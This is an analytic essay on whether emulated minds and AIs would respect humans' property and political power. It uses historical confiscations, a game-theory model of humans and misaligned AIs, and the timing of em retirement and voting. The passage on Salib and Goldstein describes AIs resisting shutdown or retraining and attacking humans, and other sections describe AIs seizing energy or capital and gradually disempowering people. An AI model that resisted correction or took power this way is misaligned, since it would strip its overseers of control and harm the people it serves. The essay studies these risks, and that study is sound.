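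Colonisers often wanted native people's land and had little use for their labour. Sharing legal forms with the colonisers did not protect the Cherokee in Georgia. They adopted a written constitution in 1827, published a newspaper and took their case to the United States Supreme Court, which ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. State officials ignored the ruling, and the president would not enforce it. Georgia gave the land away by lottery, and in 1838 federal troops forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave.

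Colonisers sometimes took land through shared law. From 1887 the United States broke up tribal reservations into private plots, and the government sold much of the land left over to settlers. Native American landholdings fell from 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Many owners had sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Giving humans the same property law as ems could carry a similar risk if humans did not understand the taxes and contracts that came with it.

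The table compares some of these owners with humans in an em economy, who would be outnumbered, slow to react and no longer needed.

| Owners | Outnumbered | Slow or far away | No longer needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bondholders after 1815 | Yes | No | No | Full payment |
| Pensioners in rich democracies today | Yes | No | Mostly | Payment, with some cuts |
| German savers, 1914–1923 | No | No | No | Loss of nearly everything |
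| French holders of tsarist bonds, 1918 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loss of nearly everything |
| Ugandan Asians, 1972 | Yes | No | No | Expulsion and loss of most property |
| Cherokee in Georgia, 1830s | Yes | No | Yes | Expulsion and loss of land |

The French bondholders are the closest match for biological humans in general, although they kept everything they owned in France. The Cherokee are the best match for humans who own land or energy that ems want. Today's pensioners, Hanson's preferred comparison, resemble retired ems much more than they resemble biological humans.

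Six selected cases cannot show how often confiscation happens, because historians write about seizures and few people record the far more common years in which owners kept their property. The cases do show that shared institutions fail most easily when a government can single out owners who lack votes and allies.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask how law could keep the peace between humans and misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals conflict with what people want. They consider AIs that are too strong for people to control reliably but too weak to defeat people without risk. Under present law, such an AI is its owner's property. The owner has strong reasons to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has strong reasons to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Each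 cell of the payoff table lists the humans' payoff first and the AIs' second.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they fight and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they would have got from peace. A promise not to attack would not help, because if the side that broke it won, no court would be left to punish it. Legal protection for AIs against being shut down would not help much either. It benefits AIs but burdens humans, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it when the burden became large.

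Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans could then trade computing power for a vaccine, for example, with a court to enforce each small bargain. In their model, every trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades each side has more than 5,000, so continued trade is worth more than a successful attack. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative.

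Trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack first. Let V be the total value of continued trade to one side, and q the chance that the other side will trade rather than attack. Trading is better if

q × V > q × 5,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000

which simplifies to q > 1,000/(V − 4,000). If V is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9 percent sure that the other will trade. If V is 10,000, it needs to be only 17 percent sure. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large, and think that legal rights would also signal peaceful intentions.

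The model leaves out the possibility that traders value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would in general just mean more trades were necessary. But if the value of each trade fell by more than 0.06 percent from the one before, even an endless series would not add up to 5,000. This limit is especially strict for fast minds, because a kilo-em that traded with a human once a calendar day would wait 2.7 subjective years between trades. For its gains to reach 5,000, it would have to discount the future by less than about 0.02 percent per subjective year. The 1,667 trades would also take more than four and a half calendar years, and Hanson expects the em era to last one or two. More frequent trades would help, but only if humans had enough to sell.

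### When humans have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not keep humans safe if humans had nothing to offer, but they think human labour could stay valuable for a long time. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might hire people for the same reason, even if it could do every job better. An AI short of energy would not hire them, because people need energy too and the AI would gain more by seizing the power supply.

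Hanson estimates that ems would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, and he expects humans to earn no wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that two economies on one planet might fight over energy, land or minerals, and that a capable enough AI might take all physical capital, leaving it in control of human incomes. The paper assumes that this does not happen, since no policy for redistributing income would matter if it did.

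Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the right to reproduce without supervision. If AIs could easily multiply and coordinate with their copies, they warn, rights might no longer give AIs a reason to keep the peace. Hanson's em economy depends on such copying. Salib and Goldstein's doubt about costly promises also applies to that economy, with the roles reversed. Once humans had nothing to sell, dividends to human shareholders would be a cost to ems, and humans would have reason to doubt that ems would keep paying them.

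Peaceful habits can, however, outlast the trade that created them. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist Saumitra Jha, who studied Hindu–Muslim violence in South Asian towns. Medieval ports, where Muslim merchants had offered Hindus access to overseas trade, were about five times less prone to riots between 1850 and 1950 than otherwise similar towns, even though Europeans had broken the Muslim merchants' hold on that trade about two centuries before. This is the most encouraging evidence for Hanson's view, since the towns had kept local institutions that supported cooperation. But minds running 1,000 times faster than humans would live through two centuries in only 73 calendar days.

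### Whether institutions would stop serving people

Ems might never need to seize anything by force. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society through small increases in what AI can do. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and public support. That need shrinks as AI replaces people. Losses in one area cause losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could be permanent.

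Their argument is about AI, but it applies to any cheap substitute for human labour, which ems would be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Ems could replace human workers without any further breakthrough, so the argument depends less on that assumption when applied to them.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) offers oil states as a parallel, arguing that governments that live on oil revenue have little incentive to look after their citizens because they do not depend on their labour. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent heavily on public jobs, subsidies and health care for their citizens. Their rulers may need little labour from citizens,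 but they still need to prevent revolt. Humans who could not threaten an em government would have less to bargain with than these citizens do.

Rich democracies also spend about 8 percent of national income on pensions, mostly for people who will never work again. This counts against any simple claim that states abandon people they don't need, but pensioners vote in large numbers. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that governments with mass armies taxed the rich more. That fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument better, since those governments needed ordinary people to fight.

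A change that was gradual for ems could ruin humans in a few months. Suppose ems ran a thousand times faster than humans, their economy doubled every month, and an em city taxed human wealth at 1 percent per subjective em year. If humans reinvested the rest at the economy's rate of growth, after one calendar year they would have about 18 percent of the wealth they started with, in an economy about 4,000 times larger.

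## Whether slow and retired minds would steady the society

Slow ems need their city to last for many calendar years. A milli-em, which runs at a thousandth of human speed, experiences less than nine hours in a calendar year, so it gains little from one year of peace and could lose most of its future in a revolution. Slow retirees would therefore seem to have a strong interest in stability, but they would also be the ems least able to act quickly.

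### Why ems would retire

An emulated brain would not wear out as a biological one does, but Hanson expects ems to retire because complex systems become inflexible as they adapt to particular conditions. Old computer programs have a similar problem, since each change makes the next one harder, until a new program costs less than another repair. Hanson put an em's useful career at perhaps a subjective century in his interview with MIT IDE, and at up to a few centuries in his summary of the book. Kilo-ems would live through one century in 37 calendar days and three centuries in 110. The career lengths are guesses, because no human has lived past 122.

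An em that could no longer earn enough to support itself might cease to exist or live on its savings. According to Reason, it might also go into storage and wake occasionally to see what had changed.

Slow retirement is cheap because hardware costs fall in proportion to speed. An em that slowed from 1,000 times human speed to human speed would cut its hardware bill by 99.9 percent. But a slower em needs just as much memory, as Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, so below a certain speed nearly all the cost is memory and slowing down further saves almost nothing. Hanson's middle estimate of that speed, based on Grace's figures, is a ten-billionth of human speed, though the true figure could be thousands of times higher or lower. At the middle estimate, an em would experience an em era of two calendar years as six thousandths of a second.

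In Overcoming Bias' *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts. They are set in their ways, slow to answer and of little use as allies, and they are closer to death than faster ems because their civilisation may collapse after very little of their own time. If kilo-em states lasted 220 subjective years on average, as ancient empires did, each would last about 80 calendar days. A milli-em would experience less than two hours per state, and an 80-year human life would span more than 360 states. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that if upheavals are as frequent in digital minds' subjective time as they have been in human history, a biological human would have to survive an implausible number of them.

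### When slow retirement pays

Slowing down gives an em's savings more time to earn interest before the em spends them, but it also leaves more time for something to go wrong. Without that interest, a fixed sum would buy no more subjective hours than at a faster speed. Hanson does not work out how much stability a retiree needs, but a simple calculation gives a rough answer.

If an em spends all its savings at once on running time, the number of subjective years it gets is its savings divided by the cost of running for one subjective year. At a million times human speed, a subjective century takes 53 minutes, so an em that spends its savings this way has little need to care whether its city survives the week.

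Now suppose the em leaves its savings invested and lives on the return, r per objective year. This pays for rW/c subjective years in every objective year. If the hazard of a collapse that destroys its savings is h per objective year, the em can expect 1/h objective years before that happens. Its expected subjective life is then

(rW/c) × (1/h) = rW/(ch)

which is longer than W/c only if r is greater than h.

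An economy that doubles every month grows at a continuous rate of 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3 per objective year. An investor who reinvested everything at a higher rate would eventually own the whole economy, so 8.3 is a reasonable ceiling for r over a long retirement. Investors who spend part of their income can earn somewhat more. If the average state lasts 220 subjective years and most ems run at 1,000 times human speed, h is 1,000/220, or about 4.5 per objective year. Slow retirement then gives an expected life about 1.8 times as long as spending quickly does.

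The advantage disappears if states last less than about 120 subjective years on average. Retirees would then do better to spend their savings as fast as they could, and would have almost no stake in the city's future.

Saving more would not change this threshold. Invested money grows at rate r but risks destruction at rate h, so on average it gains value only if r is greater than h. Averages can also mislead, because an em that went into storage for six months would have 64 times its original savings if the city survived, but the chance of that would be only about 10 percent. An em living on its returns would have a 58 percent chance of outliving one that spent quickly. That chance would be above half only if states lasted more than 173 subjective years on average.

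The table gives the shortest average state lifespan, in subjective years, at which slow retirement is worthwhile. This threshold depends heavily on the growth rate and on how fast most ems run.

| Doubling time | Most ems at 250 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 4,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7 | 28 | 111 |
| 1 month | 30 | 120 | 481 |
| 3 months | 90 | 361 | 1,443 |
| 1 year | 361 | 1,443 | 5,771 |

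For kilo-ems whose states last 220 subjective years, slow retirement is no longer worthwhile if the economy takes more than about eight weeks to double. If Caplan is right that monthly doubling is absurd, most retirees might therefore prefer to spend quickly. But ems might also run more slowly in a slower economy. If the economy doubled once a year and most ems ran at 100 times human speed, slow retirement would be worthwhile for those whose states last more than 144 subjective years.

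These figures probably overstate the danger of retirement, because they were calculated as if every change of regime wiped out all savings. If only one change in four did so, a retiree's expected life would be about seven times as long as that of an em that spent quickly. Spreading savings and archived copies over several cities would not change retirees' expected life, but it would make them much less likely to lose everything at once. It would also weaken their interest in any one city, since a retiree with savings split evenly among ten cities has only a tenth as much to lose in each.

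Halving the risk of a crisis doubles a slow retiree's expected life, but an em that spends its savings at once gains nothing. Retirees would therefore support stability most in cities that were already fairly stable. In an unstable city, they would all want to sell their investments and buy computing time, and the rush could cause the crisis they feared.

With returns this high, retirees might not be very slow. A worker who earned 1.2 times its running costs for a subjective century and saved the difference would have enough to buy about 31 subjective years. The return on those savings would let it run at about 260 times human speed. Ems with smaller savings would have to run more slowly, and those who wanted to save enough to see what came after the em era might have to as well.

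### Investors who favour stable cities

Retirees could reward stable governments by charging them less interest on loans. If lenders lose everything they lent when a city's state collapses, a city whose states last 220 subjective years on average has to offer about 0.23 percentage points more interest per subjective year than one whose states last 440. That is a large difference in an economy that grows by only 0.8 percent per subjective year. Governments would have a financial reason to avoid civil war, but lenders might be just as willing to lend to a police state that had crushed its opponents.

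Investors can withdraw their money only if they notice trouble in time, and a coup that took kilo-ems a subjective day would be over in 86 seconds of clock time.

| Event among kilo-ems | Calendar time, as a human-speed retiree would experience it | Time experienced by a milli-em |
|---|---|---|
| Coup lasting one subjective day | 86 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Crisis lasting 30 subjective days | 43 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
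| Civil war lasting 10 subjective years | 3.7 days | 5 minutes |
| State lasting 220 subjective years | 80 days | 1.9 hours |

Slow retirees could pay a fast em to watch for trouble on their behalf. One kilo-em costs as much to run as a thousand retirees at human speed, so a million retirees could hire one by spending an extra 0.1 percent each. The watchman would do a thousand subjective years of work in a calendar year, though, and its employers could barely supervise it. Retirees might prefer to use copies of themselves, restarted from the archive for each shift. But if all the copies judged the warning signs the same way, they would all sell at the same time.

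### Votes for slow minds

Weighting votes by speed, which Hanson thinks feasible, would give slow ems almost no political influence. A human-speed retiree would have a thousandth of a kilo-em's vote and a milli-em would have a millionth, so a trillion milli-ems would have the same voting power as a million kilo-ems. Hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, so votes would be roughly proportional to current spending on hardware. An em that slowed down to make its savings last would lose most of its vote.

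One vote per em would have the opposite fault, because it would give slow minds an enormous majority. The hardware budget of one kilo-em could run a million milli-em copies, each with a vote, and near the lowest sensible speed it could buy trillions of votes. Many of these slow minds would exist only to vote as their owners wished.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that when minds that reliably support any cause can be mass-produced, societies must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Their earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020), suggested that people who duplicated themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. This would stop clans from gaining votes by copying, but it could also favour retirees, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose an em makes one copy and retires, so that each has half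 a vote. If the copy then makes 999 copies of itself, the thousand workers share one half-vote while the retiree keeps the other.

The case for giving retirees extra weight is stronger among ems than among humans. *Age-Weighted Voting*, a proposal for human democracies, would give voters aged 18 to 27 six times the basic weight and reduce the weight with age, because older people have fewer years left and may care less about the distant future. A kilo-em with a century of work ahead will finish its career in 37 calendar days, while a slow retiree could hope to live for years. The retiree might well be the more far-sighted voter on matters such as protecting the power supply from a once-a-year storm.

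But votes would not help during a coup, because human-speed retirees could hardly read the news in 86 seconds, let alone agree on a response. They could vote beforehand to divide the guards between clans or to put archives out of a ruler's reach, but they would have to rely on fast ems to enforce those rules.

### Witnesses who remember earlier conflicts

Slow retirees would preserve memories that faster ems had lost. Two subjective centuries after a civil war, most kilo-ems might know about it only from records, but for a veteran who had retired to human speed when it ended, only 73 days would have passed. Veterans archived after the war would remember it even more freshly if a city woke them when another threatened.

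Such veterans would soon be a small minority. If the number of retirees doubled every month along with the economy, those who had retired more than 73 days ago would be less than a fifth of the total, and those who had retired more than a year ago would be one in 4,000.

It is also unclear whether memories of war prevent another one. Turchin's 50-year cycle of unrest assumes that they do, but countries that have just had a civil war are unusually likely to have another. Cincotta and Madsen, in *Population Age Structure and Its Relation to Civil Conflict*, note that researchers studying how a population's age affects conflict often leave such countries out for this reason. Memory may still restrain people, because poverty, weak government and spare weapons often outlast a war and could outweigh that restraint.

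Seven African countries had mixed success in keeping the peace after their wars. In 2011, according to New Security Beat, the sociologist Marc Sommers pointed to Angola, Burundi, Liberia, Mozambique, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and South Sudan as young societies that had negotiated an end to their wars. Everyone over about 20 could remember the fighting. Within five years, South Sudan was in civil war again, and armed clashes had returned to Burundi and Mozambique. The other four avoided civil war in that period.

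Comparing individuals helps to separate the effects of memory from those of a country's other troubles. In a 2014 study of national leaders, Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam found that those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were the most likely to start military disputes, and that former rebels were also more likely than most to do so. Soldiers may learn caution from combat, while successful rebels may learn that violence works. A city that wanted its veterans to argue for peace would therefore have to consider their past experience when choosing which ones to wake.

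A 2016 review by Michal Bauer and colleagues found that people who had lived through wartime violence tended to cooperate more and take a larger part in community life afterwards. But they often directed this cooperation toward their own group. If an em's own group is its clan, veterans might strengthen the loyalties that make a war between clans possible. Whoever controlled the archives could also wake only those veterans whose grudges were most useful.

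### Retirees as neutral officials

Because retirees no longer compete for work, they might make good judges, auditors or election officials. They would not be fully neutral, since they would own shares and belong to clans that were still competing. They would also be too slow unless they returned to working speed. If a human-speed judge took a week to decide a case, kilo-ems, which run 1,000 times faster than humans, would wait 19 subjective years.

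A court could store a copy of a respected retiree and run a fast duplicate of it for each case. Every duplicate would start with the same experience and no stake in the previous dispute. But anyone who stole a copy could rehearse arguments on it until one worked, then use that argument in court. The court could guard against this by choosing at random from many retired judges, if enough clans produced good ones.

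Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement between rivals. Two rivals could build one together so that both understood it, but this fails if one side cannot spot a flaw the other has hidden. Alternatively, the less expert side could design it and the more expert side inspect it, which requires the less expert side to be able to design a capable enough system. For many purposes, a treaty bot would need human-level ability or better. In Hanson's scenario, no AI other than ems is that capable, so copies of ems would have to do the job.

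A treaty bot could work at whatever speed a dispute required and, unlike a retired judge, would not need to own anything. But it could also make tyranny permanent, as could Shulman's police force of copies. Bostrom and Shulman think the technology is better at enforcing agreements than at helping rivals reach them.

Another proposal would give stored minds a useful role without having them rule. A copy of a mind saved before a modification could observe the modification's effects and decide whether to approve it. For example, if a government wanted to make its officials more obedient, their saved copies could meet the altered officials and veto the change. This would work only if the government did not control the archives.

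### Whether older minds are calmer

Hanson expects most ems to be near the age of peak productivity, which he puts at 50 or more subjective years, and he thinks this would make them more peaceful than a younger population. Part of the evidence comes from research on youth bulges, which are unusually large populations of young adults. In *A Clash of Generations*, Urdal (2012) found that between 1950 and 2000, a country's risk of a new internal armed conflict rose by more than 4 percent for each percentage point increase in the share of its adult population aged 15 to 24. The study controlled for development, democracy and earlier conflict.

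Earlier studies by Fearon and Laitin and by Collier and Hoeffler had found no effect of youth. Urdal argues that they mismeasured the youth bulge by dividing the number of young adults by the whole population, including children. Countries with high birth rates have many children, so this measure makes their youth bulges look small even if young adults greatly outnumber older adults. His objection is convincing because most theories of youthful revolt concern competition between younger and older adults.

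Even a large effect of age would do little to offset the speed of em minds. If Urdal's 4 percent held all the way down to zero young adults, a society without them would have about a quarter of the conflict risk of a country where they made up 35 percent of adults. Kilo-ems would still have about 250 times as many conflicts per calendar year as that country.

Part of the effect may also come from the size of a generation rather than the youth of its minds. Urdal explains that members of a large generation compete with one another for jobs, so they earn less and have less to lose by joining a rebellion. University expansion can worsen this if it produces more graduates than the economy can employ. In results published by the Wilson Center, Urdal found that youth bulges went with a higher risk of terrorism when university education was expanding, but he found no such interaction for armed conflict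 or riots. A clan that trained one em and made a million copies could create the same competition for jobs among minds with 50 years' experience.

*Youth Bulges and Civil Conflict* offers better evidence about cause and effect. It uses droughts in people's birth years to explain differences in the size of age groups in sub-Saharan Africa. A 1 percent increase in the number of people aged 15 to 19 raised the chance that a low-intensity conflict was under way by 2.3 percentage points, but increases in the adjacent age groups had no such effect. A drought could also damage survivors' health or schooling, which might affect conflict independently of the age group's size. If the effect is limited to the late teens, though, most ems would already be past that age when they were scanned.

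Wars between countries show a similar but less direct pattern. *The Demographic Transition Theory of War* (Brooks, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) argues that countries with young populations can recruit more soldiers, pay them less and motivate them more easily. The Transnational's *The older we get the less warlike we become* (2019) adds that pensions compete with military spending and that parents with small families are less willing to risk a child in battle. Few of these reasons apply to ems, because a government could copy a willing soldier at any age and no parents would have to lose an only child.

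In *Article Review 126* (2019), the demographer Richard Cincotta finds the statistical link between older populations and peace convincing but says the research cannot separate its causes. The risk of conflict between states was highest at a median age of about 20, when a country had roughly a four in a thousand chance of a new conflict each year, and fell after about 30. Stable liberal democracy also tends to arrive at a median age of about 29, so democracy could explain some of the peace that comes with age, or age could explain some of the peace between democracies. Cincotta adds that revolutions become less common as populations age, but ethnic conflicts hardly do. An older population may therefore do little to prevent conflict in cities divided between clans, because clans would resemble ethnic groups more than political movements.

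In 2001, Hanson used similar data to forecast a steep fall in war deaths. He estimated that when the number of men aged 15 to 29 for every 100 older men fell by ten, a country's typical war deaths fell by a factor of two to three. The world average was falling from 77 in 1990 towards a projected 47 in 2020, so he predicted that typical war deaths would at least halve every decade. For average deaths, which a few very violent countries could dominate, he suggested a fall of perhaps 30 percent per decade. War deaths worldwide did fall for some years, but they rose again in the 2010s with the war in Syria. According to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, 2022 was the deadliest year for organised violence since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Much of the killing that year was in Ukraine, which Russia had invaded although both countries had median ages of about 40. A few big wars cannot refute a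 general tendency, and Haas (2025), in *The Coming Pax Geriatrica*, still expects ageing to bring fewer wars, but these wars do show that an ageing population is a weak safeguard against the largest ones.

Old leaders may not be peaceful even if old populations are. In 2005, Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Stam found that older leaders were generally more likely than younger ones to start and escalate military disputes, though not in personal dictatorships. The finding is relevant to em cities because their leaders could stay in office for a subjective century or more.

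Older people differ from younger ones in their bodies, their experience and often their wealth, but these differences would not develop together in ems. An em scanned at 30 might keep the brain chemistry of a 30-year-old for a subjective century, unless somebody adjusted it. It would gain experience, but the studies of leaders and veterans suggest that experience can make people either more cautious or more confident. Working ems would gain little wealth, because their wages would barely cover their costs. Retirees would have savings to protect, so they are the most likely to become peaceful with age. But if states collapsed so often that retirees were better off spending everything quickly, they too would have little reason to care about stability.

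### How powerful retirees could provoke revolt

Retirees with enough power to prevent sudden change could also prevent necessary change. *Youth Bulges, Exclusion and Instability* (Paasonen and Urdal 2016) reports that the people who protested during the Arab Spring were the youngest and most educated, in a region that offered young people few economic or political opportunities. It adds that governments may respond to large youth populations with more repression. Newly copied em workers could be in the same position, since they might be as old and skilled as the retirees in charge and still have to wait subjective decades for any influence.

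Constitutional protection for slow voters could make fast workers wait intolerably long for reform. If human-speed retirees had a calendar month to debate every major reform, kilo-ems would wait 82 subjective years, which is most of a career. Workers might obey a bad law for that long, or they might revolt. The vote-sharing rule would increase the risk of revolt, because retirees could hold half of a clan's voting power while a thousand workers shared the rest.

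The late Soviet Union shows how old rulers can delay change without preventing it. By the early 1980s, the average age of the Politburo, its ruling committee, was about 70. Leonid Brezhnev and his two successors died in office within 28 months. Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985 at the age of 54, began reforms, and lost control of them. The state collapsed six years later. Its economic and national problems would have been hard to solve under any leader, so younger rulers might not have saved it. But Gorbachev had the chance to try reform because his predecessors died, and em rulers who did not die would not create that opening.

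Wealth alone would probably not give retirees much power. Athenaeum Review (2025) asks whether long lives and compound interest automatically favour the old, even as rapid progress makes their knowledge obsolete. They would favour the old only if the old kept reinvesting. If a retiree spends all its returns, its wealth stays the same while the economy doubles every month, so after a year its share of the economy is about 4,000 times smaller. Retirees could obstruct reform for long only if the law gave them a veto, or if they reinvested most of their income, leaving little to pay for running their own minds.

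Fast workers might not need to overthrow retirees who held such a veto, because they could declare an emergency, pass the reform and enforce it for subjective years before most retirees knew about it. They would find it harder to justify evading a short fixed delay. If human-speed voters had one calendar hour to object, kilo-ems would wait about six subjective weeks. Milli-ems would still be left out, since they would experience the hour as less than four seconds.
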